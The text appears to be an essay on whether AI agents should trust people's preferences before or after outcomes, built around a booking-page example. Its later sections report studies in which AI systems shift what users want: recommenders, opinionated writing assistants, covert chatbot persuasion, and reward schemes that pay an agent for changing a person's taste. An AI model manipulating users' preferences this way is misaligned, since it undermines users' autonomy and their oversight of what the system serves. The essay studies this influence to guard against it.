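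Written requirements may still be necessary even when clients can see a working version. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) argues that they matter more again, because an agent needs more detailed instructions than an expert developer does. *AI for software engineering* (2025) adds that clients have always relied on programmers to correct slightly wrong requirements with common sense. An AI system that builds exactly what the client asked for will reproduce any mistakes in the request.

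Many developers now have an agent write a specification before it writes the program. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people who work this way, online discussions, and the files of 266 software projects. It found that developers wrote specifications mainly for new features and often skipped them for prototypes, small tasks and urgent repairs. Because the tasks were different to begin with, comparing work that had a specification with work that didn't is misleading.

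The specification can itself serve as a draft. The agent usually writes it, and the developer reads and corrects it. One developer reads it asking, "is that what I want?" Another said that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". But the specification didn't settle everything, because developers' intentions kept changing as they built. Many users also read only part of these documents or had another AI system check them, so they had less chance to learn what they wanted by reading them.

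Most of the developers said that specifications made the agent more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that had used the method for months wrote online that they "couldn't prove it improved the code."

Experienced developers seem to combine the two approaches, as the Aalborg teams did. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines what four prominent early users wrote about their work in 2025. All four decided on a purpose, constraints and success criteria before handing over a task. They also had agents build prototypes of several approaches and chose the most promising. The researchers picked these four partly for their skill and reputation, so a studio owner may well work differently.

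People with little technical knowledge face an extra risk. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), both experts and novices began with a long description of the chart they wanted and rarely read the AI's code. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) points out that engineers who built traditional prototypes generally knew which shortcuts they had taken. Prototypes made by AI can look finished, and their makers often can't tell what is missing. The owner could click through W for an hour without learning what happens when two students book the last place at the same time.

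Satisfaction may also depend little on whether people get what they asked for. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), people asked AI systems for whole programs and gave the results middling ratings. These ratings had almost no correlation with whether people complained about unmet requirements (r = −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship). Perhaps some of the requirements hadn't mattered much to them. But if nearly everyone had an unmet requirement, the correlation would be weak evidence either way. To find out whether the owner is satisfied, an agent should ask her rather than count the requests it has fulfilled.

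### Better results or only different requests?

Suppose 100 studio owners ask for P after reading a description, and 40 of them switch to W after trying drafts. If W suits 30 of those 40 better and P suits the other 10 better, the drafts produce a net gain of 20 better choices. If W suits 20 better and P suits the other 20 better, there is no net gain. An agent's records would show 40 changed requests in both cases.

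To find out which is true, researchers could give some owners drafts and others only the descriptions, the relevant facts and the same amount of time to think. Each owner would then use the page they had asked for, and the researchers would compare how satisfied the two groups were. None of the studies of software or criteria drift did this. Kwan and Berry explain that controlled experiments need many repetitions, which limits them to small problems, and that companies will hardly ever pay to build a real system twice. Coding agents make repeated builds much more practical, at least for something the size of a booking page.

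So far, drafts seem to improve the things people can experience in them. The prototyping students' programs were easier to use, the internet companies that got early feedback made better products, and people can notice misunderstandings in a working version that they might miss in a description. There is less evidence that drafts lead people to better preferences. The studies of criteria drift show that standards change, but not whether people are happier with the results. Drafts may even make the hidden parts of a program worse by taking time and attention away from them, which would fit the prototyping teams' low robustness scores.

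The agent can therefore write down what the owner wants before showing her a draft, and ask why whenever her request changes. If she says she hadn't realised how often her classes fill up, the agent can check her records. If she says she just likes W, it could show her an equally polished draft of P before treating this as a preference. The agent should also explain to her that two students could book the last place at once, and test that the finished page can handle it, because she is unlikely to discover this problem by clicking through a draft.

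## Is judgement after the outcome better than judgement before it?

On the third view, we should trust the studio owner's judgement after a month with the waiting list because she knows more by then. But she has also learned to use W, told her students about it and stopped thinking about P, and these changes have little to do with knowledge. Her later judgement deserves more authority than her earlier ones only if her added knowledge matters more than these other changes.

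### How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. In a well-known 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the first few years after the university decided whether to give them tenure, which is a permanent job. They also asked people who had already received such a decision how happy they were. On a seven-point scale, the averages were about:

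| | With tenure | Without tenure | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted happiness | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported happiness | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

Different people made the predictions and the reports, so the study doesn't show how wrong any one professor was. But the predicted difference is five times the reported one, which is hard to explain by who was in each group.

In *Affective forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) use the term "impact bias" for people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to an event. One cause is that people think about the event and forget what else will be happening in their lives. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened, which helps them recover, especially from bad events.

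Some of the bias may come from the questions. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people often predict how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, reports that people are usually right about whether they will feel good or bad.

That accuracy is less helpful than it sounds when a choice involves a trade-off. Suppose the owner expects phone calls to bother her by 6 a month and running a waiting list to bother her by 4, so she picks W. But she would get used to the calls, which would then bother her by only 2, while the list would bother her by 3. She correctly predicted that both would be a nuisance, but still picked the wrong page. This is the best case for the third view, because only somebody who has lived with the calls or the list can say how much they matter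 once they are familiar.

### Liking what cannot be changed

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, ran a photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student took twelve pictures of things that mattered to them at the university, printed two in a darkroom and then had to give one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, and others had to make a final choice on the spot. The study also compared students who predicted how much they would like their print several days later with students who made the choice and reported their liking by email.

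The students who could swap their prints liked them less than those who couldn't, though the forecasters had expected no difference. Gilbert and Ebert explain this with what they call a psychological immune system, which leads people to notice an outcome's good points once they can't change it. While they still can, they keep looking for faults. In a later study with art posters, most people wanted to be in the group that could change its mind, even though this would leave them less satisfied.

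The photography study is small, with an average of 16 students in each of its four groups. It also doesn't show that the satisfied students were mistaken, since they may really have enjoyed their pictures more. But they would probably have come to enjoy the other picture in the same way, so their satisfaction was no guide to which print to keep.

An agent could apparently make the owner happier with W by making W hard to remove, but this would work equally well for P or for a page worse than both. The result also counts a little against the switch that Sugden's criterion would add to the page, since a person who can turn the waiting list off at any time may never become content with it. As a compromise, the agent could agree with her on a date for deciding, and leave the switch where she can find it afterwards.

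### Judging by luck

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles, together with the results. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with heart disease knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. The students understood that they had all the information the decision maker had, so the result should not have affected how they judged the decision. But they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good.

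The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, who each judged both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, who each saw only a good or a bad outcome, and again found that people rated decisions more favourably after a success. So this bias is well established, at least for short written cases.

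An outcome can also be good evidence. If most of the owner's classes fill up during the month, she learns something about future months, but very little if they filled up because a famous teacher visited. She may not be able to tell in hindsight which was the case, but the agent can compare the month's bookings with those of the previous year.

Because of luck, judgements made after the outcome can favour the worse agent even when everybody judges their own case correctly. Suppose one agent tests what happens when two students pay for the last place at once, and another agent skips the test. Skipping it saves each owner 1 unit of trouble, but causes 40 units for the one owner in twenty whose payments go wrong. On average, skipping the test leaves owners worse off by 40/20 − 1 = 1 unit. Yet if a developer asks owners after a year which agent they would rather have had, 19 out of 20 will name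 the careless one, and they will be right about their own case. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives the careless agent a lead of ln(19), or about 2.9. Training on simulated hindsight, as in RLHS, has the same problem if each rater sees one outcome and only says which agent was better. To avoid it, developers have to record how bad the bad outcomes were as well as how often people were pleased.

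### Liking what one has chosen

The owner picked W herself, and that may have made her like it more. Jack Brehm designed the classic test of this effect in 1956, and *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes it. People rate several items, choose between some pairs of them, and then rate everything again. On average, they rate the chosen items higher than before and the rejected ones lower, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation, as Lee and Holyoak (2023) note, is that people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something they like about as much as what they chose, and they change their opinions to reduce the discomfort.

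For about fifty years, most psychologists took the spreading as proof that choices change preferences. Then Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that it would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose somebody rates a toaster and a coffee maker 5 points each. Her lasting liking is 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the coffee maker, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and happened to coincide this time. Asked to choose, she takes the toaster 80% of the time. Her second ratings will on average match her lasting likings, so the chosen item will average 1 point higher than the rejected one when she took the toaster and 1 point lower when she took the coffee maker. The average spread is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Someone using Brehm's method would conclude that choosing caused this spread, when the choice only revealed a preference that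 the first ratings missed.

The solution is to add a group that gives both ratings before choosing. Their choices reveal just as much about what they like, but can't affect ratings they have already given. If people who choose after the first rating but before the second show more spreading than this group, the extra must come from the choice. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw in this or other ways. They found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which suggests that choosing moderately changes what people like.

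Choosing may not change preferences for everything. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large experiment with lotteries, in which participants' decisions affected what they earned, and found no sign that choosing a lottery made people more likely to choose it again. Perhaps choosing has less influence on things that people can evaluate by calculation. A booking page, like a photograph, is harder to evaluate that way, so the owner's choice between the drafts may have raised her later opinion of W somewhat. An effect of this size could change which page someone prefers when the two are close, but it would rarely reverse a clear preference.

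### Defending a choice that one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in some trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and otherwise confidently explained a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. People notice more often when the subject matters to them. In a later survey about moral questions, they caught between a third and a half of the answers that the experimenters had reversed.

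False beliefs about a past choice can also influence later choices. Johansson et al. (2013) had people choose between the same faces a second time. People were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had led them to think they had chosen it, and they rated it as more attractive. Chen and Risen's objection has little force here, because people had originally chosen the other face. In another experiment, the same group secretly reversed people's answers to political questions and found that this shifted how they intended to vote.

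In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on people who rate AI outputs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained half of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One person had chosen a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

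Some participants probably noticed more than they said. Several described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task, even though they hadn't objected to any at the time. Altogether, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some explanations also fitted the reply the person had originally chosen. And people who had read two similar texts once, and could no longer see the other one, may have forgotten which one they had chosen.

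The result casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their labels, although Wu presents it as a threat to RLHF. It shows that when people later explain a choice, they may explain whichever reply the screen shows as their choice, even if they chose the other one. In ordinary annotation, the software records the choice when the rater makes it, and nobody swaps the replies afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that any labels are wrong, let alone 91% of them. If labels did go wrong for some other reason, developers might not notice. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

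Language models don't easily solve this problem. Wu told fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some relied on rereading their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when the conversation still included its explanation, and 51.7% of the time when it included only its choice. Models that corrected a false claim stated calmly also tended to give in when somebody disagreed with them.

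If an agent reminds the owner, "You chose W so that students could queue," she may agree and add reasons, even if she chose it because she was tired of the phone. The agent would do better to store her exact words at the time and show them to her before asking whether she still agrees.

### Whose ratings should set health priorities?

Health economists have to choose between the two kinds of judgement whenever they compare treatments for different illnesses. They usually measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year with most illnesses falls in between. To find the value of a year with a particular illness, researchers can ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. Someone who answers "six" values a year with the illness at 0.6.

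The value given to a health state depends on who is asked. David Sackett and George Torrance reported in 1978 that, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. A gap of this size can change which programme a health service should fund. Suppose it can afford only one of two. The first gives a dialysis patient ten years in full health instead of ten years on dialysis, and the second gives a patient who would otherwise die ten more years on dialysis. Using the public's value, the first programme gains the equivalent of 6.1 years in full health and the second gains 3.9. Using the patients' value, the gains are 4.4 and 5.6, so the second programme is better.

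| | Gain by the public's values | Gain by patients' values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten healthy years instead of ten on dialysis | 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 | 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 |
| Ten years on dialysis instead of death | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 |

By the public's values the service should pay for the cure, and by the patients' values it should keep more people alive on dialysis.

Part of the gap comes from adaptation, in which people's feelings move back towards their earlier level while their new circumstances stay the same. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people record their mood several times a day for a week. They found little evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people expected them to be. Patients know what dialysis is like, so they seem to be better judges of how it affects mood. Their mood had mostly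 recovered, but they still very much wanted to be well. Their value of 0.56 means that they would give up more than four of every ten years to be healthy.

People who have experienced the same outcome can still disagree about how good it is. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues studied current and former colostomy patients. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Current patients valued life with a colostomy more highly than did former patients, whose operations had been reversed. The former patients' valuations were close to the public's. Both patient groups were judging from experience, so experience alone can't settle which group to believe. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may be making the best of something they can't change.

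Health authorities answer this question differently. In England, the body that decides which treatments the health service should fund uses the general public's ratings of life with an illness. One argument is that the public pays for the service, and that people who don't yet know which illness they will get can divide the money fairly. Another is that patients who adapt well would lose priority for having coped, because their ratings make a cure look less valuable. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines has preferred patients' own ratings, on the grounds that patients know what the condition is like. Many disabled people also object to using the public's ratings, because a low rating for life with a disability makes extending that life look less worthwhile.

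As the table shows, using patients' ratings favours keeping people alive with an illness, while using the public's favours curing it. Some health economists suggest telling members of the public how patients adapt before asking them for a value. This at least corrects a factual mistake, and it leaves the decision about priorities to the people who pay for health care and may one day need it. Similarly, an agent could tell a new owner that most owners stop noticing the phone after a few weeks, and still let her decide whether she wants to stop noticing it.

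### Why expected gladness is not a justification

People often decide by asking what they will be glad they did. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and this seems a good reason to work.

Harman then describes a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad that the child exists. But she would be better off waiting until she is older, and hardly anybody thinks that her future gladness is a good reason not to wait. Harman argues that, as a mother, the girl can fully accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that has this child in it. Harman rejects the objection that love would be clouding her judgement.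 The preference is reasonable because she loves a particular person, and that reason doesn't exist before the birth.

Harman uses the case to refute a principle that seems to support the third view:

*If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be at least as well informed and as good a judge, she should prefer it now.*

The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. If the owner expects to learn that her classes fill up, she should believe it already. But what it is reasonable for a person to want can change with their attachments and character, so a later preference can be perfectly reasonable without being any guide to what that person should have chosen earlier.

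If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that too. She can still choose wrongly, because one of the two lives is likely to be much harder. Nor can she just choose the option she would be *more* glad of, because the stronger feeling can favour the worse decision. Harman imagines a mother of four who can only just make ends meet, and whose whole family would be worse off if she had another baby. If she had it, she would love it intensely and couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she decided against it, she would be only mildly glad, since prudence doesn't inspire the same passion.

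Harman still thinks expected gladness is usually a good sign that an option is better, as with the paper, because the same facts that make the option better also make the person glad. It isn't a good sign when the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to somebody or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The owner probably isn't attached to a booking page as a mother is to a child. But if she hires Tom to look after the waiting list and becomes fond of him, she could come to say she is glad to have W when she means she is glad to have Tom.

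### What "as judged by themselves" means

Economists and lawyers have had the same argument about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in their 2008 book *Nudge* that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase leaves open whether people should judge before the nudge or after it.

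The timing of the judgement often makes no difference. A patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets will be glad of a text message reminder both beforehand and afterwards. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that other cases are harder. In one, an employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Either plan therefore passes the test of making Mary better off by her own judgement. Sunstein concludes that the employer then has to ask directly which plan would be better for Mary's welfare, or look at what well-informed people select when they make an active choice. The test still rules out any plan that she would dislike.

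Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, replies that this assumes too much about how settled people are afterwards. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but would have declined if the doctor had stressed the risks. Sunstein describes him as content either way. Sugden imagines him reading a website about the risks just before the operation and wishing he had decided differently. If the way the options were presented influenced his choice, it can also influence his opinion of that choice, so whether he is glad afterwards depends on how somebody asks, as the price people give for a keyboard does.

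Sugden's point is good, and an agent can partly check for it. It could ask the owner about W one day after mentioning the students who got places from the queue, and on another day after mentioning those who took a place and never came. If she is glad both times, her opinion at least stays the same after opposite reminders. Sunstein's problem would remain, since she might be just as consistently glad of P.

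In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, where people may be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that looking at welfare directly may settle such cases, although two lives that are good in different ways can be hard to compare. The problem is more serious when one person decides for another, as an assistant may. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) argues that there are limits to how far "you'll be glad I did it" can justify such a decision, especially if it may change who the other person becomes.

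Somebody could try to repair the test by asking both before and afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this can fail too. A childless person is thinking of adopting, and values the two lives as follows:

| When | Life as a parent | Life without children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before deciding | 128 | 120 |
| After adopting | 12 | 8 |
| After not adopting | 128 | 120 |

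This person prefers parenthood beforehand, would be glad of it afterwards, and would regret not having adopted. But adopting would leave them with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120. Pettigrew's solution is to use a weighted total of present and future values, as he has proposed for transformative experiences. If present values get three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, and the childless life scores 120. The childless life scores higher as long as future values get more than about 7% of the weight, so the exact weights hardly matter here. They would matter a lot in closer cases, and Pettigrew accepts that many people have never settled on any.

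### Would she have been glad of the other page?

The agent should therefore ask whether the owner would also have been glad of P. Her answer about W means something different in each case:

| With W | With P | What the agent can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glad | Sorry | Good evidence for W, unless she would be much less satisfied overall with the page she prefers |
| Glad | Glad | Her gladness doesn't favour either page |
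| Sorry | Glad | Good evidence for P |
| Sorry | Sorry | She may need a third page |

The agent has observed only that she is glad of W, which fits the first two rows. If most owners end up content with whatever they have, her gladness is weak evidence that W is better for her, and a complaint would have been much more informative. Suppose that 95% of owners for whom W really is better are glad of it after a month, and so are 80% of owners for whom P is better, because they have adapted to W or had a good month. If the agent started out thinking that the two pages were equally likely to be better for her, her gladness should raise its confidence in W from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If she had said that she was sorry, its confidence should have fallen to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

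She can't reliably answer the question about P by imagining it, because that would be another affective forecast. An agent that works for many studios could instead give W to some owners and P to others at random, with their consent, and compare how satisfied they are. If 85% of one group and 84% of the other are glad, the pages are about equally easy to live with, and an owner's gladness doesn't show which is better. But the comparison describes owners in general, and this owner may be unusual.

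After a month with P, she would have experienced both options, as the former colostomy patients had and Mary in her cheap plan had not. The photography study suggests that she may like each page less during a trial than she would if it were permanent. This shouldn't matter much as long as it lowers her opinion of both by a similar amount, so the agent should present each month as a trial and not let her think that either page is final. Without a trial, the agent can at least ask what annoys her about W and check whether P would have avoided it.

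If she would be glad of either page, the agent needs some other reason to choose. It can count missed bookings, students who waited for nothing and hours she spent on the phone, all of which it can measure without waiting for her to get used to a page. One page could still do clearly better on these measures, just as waiting is better for the fourteen-year-old's prospects even though she would be glad either way. If neither page does, the agent can keep the one that is simpler to run and tell her that, as far as it can see, she would have been happy with the other one too.

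## How far does the system shape the preferences it learns?

If the studio owner could be happy with either page, the agent's choice of drafts may decide which one she wants. An agent that shows her three versions of W and none of P will probably record a preference for W. If it treats that preference as something it discovered about her, it is partly learning from its own behaviour.

Preference influence occurs when a system changes what the person it serves wants. This can happen by accident, and it can be welcome, since people often hire teachers and therapists to help change what they want. But it makes "learn what the person wants and provide it" an incomplete instruction, because the agent can also succeed by changing the person's preferences to match what it provides.

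### A model in which tastes can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, probabilities of what follows each action, and one reward function that scores every step. In their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change along the way. It has five parts:

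(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as which page is online.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, θ, includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T gives the probability of each next state and next θ, given the current ones and the agent's action.
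- R_θ is the reward function she uses when her cognitive state is θ.

Influence enters through T, because an action can change θ as well as the page. Constructive Alignment builds on models of this kind.

A programmer could treat the person's taste, θ, as part of the state and use an ordinary planning algorithm. The algorithm would then predict how that taste will change, but somebody would still have to decide which of the person's tastes to use to score the plan. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

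### Two months of drafts

Suppose an owner already has P and likes plain pages. In each of two months, the agent can leave P alone, or show her only drafts of W and put W online. If she sees only W drafts, she likes extra features from the following month onwards. Leaving P alone doesn't change her taste. A month with each page is worth:

| | If she likes plain pages | If she likes extras |
| --- | --- | --- |
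| P | 2 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 4 |

The agent has four possible plans. We can score both months by the taste she starts with, score each month by her taste at the start of that month, or score both by the taste she ends up with:

| Plan | Initial taste | Current taste | Final taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, then P | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P, then W | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| W, then P | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| W, then W | 2 | 5 | 8 |

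For example, if the agent provides W twice, she rates the first month 1 because she still likes plain pages, and the second month 4 because her taste has changed. Rating each month by her taste at the time gives a total of 5, which is more than the 4 she would get from keeping P.

The agent should therefore keep P if her initial taste counts, and change her taste if her current or final taste counts. More data about her would not settle which taste counts, because in this example the agent already knows exactly what she likes, what she would come to like and how to bring that about.

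The result for current taste also depends on putting both tastes on the same scale, which was a problem for Pettigrew's weighted total too. If both numbers in the right-hand column of the first table were halved, providing W twice would score 1 + 2 = 3, and the agent should keep P.

### Why no choice of taste works everywhere

Each way of scoring has some merit. Current taste seems right because she is the one using the page at the time, but scoring by it rewards a system for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions, such a system will always change the person's preferences over a long enough period if her average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. In the example, she gets 4 a month after the change and 2 without it, so two months are enough. They think systems that recommend videos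 or posts already score roughly by current taste when developers train them to collect clicks over a long period.

An agent that considered only the coming month would leave her taste alone, because W would score 1 and P would score 2. But planning only for the short term has risks too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an immediate click but makes people trust the site less afterwards. Only a system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

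Scoring by final taste follows the third view, that people judge best in retrospect. It also gives the agent the strongest incentive to influence the owner's taste. Even with only one month, W would score 4, because she would judge that month by the taste the drafts had given her.

Scoring by initial taste can prevent her from ever changing her mind, though it looks safer. Suppose she visits another studio after the first month and comes back wanting a waiting list. The agent would still provide P, and it would have no reason not to talk her out of the idea if it could. This method doesn't rule out influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

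A compromise is to score each month by the taste she would have had without the agent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she would have come to like extras by the second month anyway. In that month, W is worth 2.5 on average and P is worth 1.5, so the best plan is P and then W, with a total of 4.5. This method allows for her changing her mind, but gives the agent no credit for teaching her anything she wouldn't have learned alone.

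Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is that the agent act on a plan only if every reward function she could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the agent rules out any plan if another is better by one taste and no worse by the others, then picks from those left. With these numbers, only keeping P passes. If the agent could also make P load faster, adding 0.2 a month by either taste, the rule would allow that. But the agent could not introduce her to waiting lists, however much she would come to like them.

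All of this follows from the numbers, which don't describe how her taste changed. Most people would object to drafts that swayed her with their appearance and welcome drafts that showed her how often her classes fill up, though the two cases have the same five parts and the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples and conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the model. In those cases, somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

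The examples are small and invented. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would, which depends on how much real systems influence people's preferences.

### Changing people's answers to suit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, researchers deliberately influenced people's answers. Participants learned a delivery-van game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared pairs of short route segments. RLHF algorithms usually assume that people prefer the segment that collects more points. A rival model assumes that people prefer the segment with fewer mistakes, so they might favour a van heading straight for the destination when the segment ends over one that has gone off course to collect coins.

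The researchers tried three ways of making people's answers fit one model or the other:

| What they changed | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed each route's points, or the size of its mistakes | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both models |
| Trained people to compare routes by points or by mistakes | 10 | Yes, for both models |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly, and clearly only for points |

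In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other participants answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to favour a third model made people's answers fit the mistakes model instead. Developers who reword a question can therefore change the answers without knowing in advance how.

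The researchers say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is believable in the game because they had taught everyone how many points each outcome was worth. The change was also useful, because the algorithm usually learned the point values better from the adjusted answers. But an owner with no settled view of booking pages has no such point values. If the agent asks her which page has better immediate outcomes, she may start to care more about immediate outcomes.

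The study also shows that a preference model's good fit to its data is weak evidence that the model describes people, because they may have learned from the interface to answer as the model predicts.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Studies of writing assistants come closer to the owner's situation, because people react to text that a system shows them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

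People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey soon after the writing, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

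Laziness explains only part of the result. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% of the people the assistant agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and by analysing the records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished thinking of their own ideas. The writers then spent their time deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, and built on it if they did. They still felt in control because they could edit anything.

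This is a problem for the second view, which recommends drafts because people find it easier to react than to invent. Reacting may be easier partly because the draft replaces thinking they would otherwise have done. Even if the owner rejects every feature of W, she may have spent the afternoon thinking about waiting lists when she might have thought of something better.

In a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of influence on more political subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes moved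 by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggested text. The suggestions also had more effect when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as a list of arguments, so the new information in them can't explain the whole change.

In all these studies, the researchers made the assistant as one-sided as they could. Ordinary assistants will usually have weaker leanings, so their effects should be smaller.

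### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best evidence that such effects can be small outside the laboratory. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

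Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so it may have had few chances to argue. But real chatbots also have to wait, and the researchers conclude that experiments in which people must have a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) had argued a week earlier, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that the large effects found in experiments were not visible in real politics.

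The effect of open persuasion also fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, 1.9 points of that shift remained.

An agent probably has more influence on a taste for booking pages than on a political opinion. People have usually heard both sides of a political question and know which side their friends and party are on, so a chatbot is only one of many influences. The owner may hear about waiting lists only from the agent. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and they suggest that people without strong attitudes may infer what they think from what they have just written. An owner who has spent an hour adjusting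 a waiting list could likewise conclude that she must want one.

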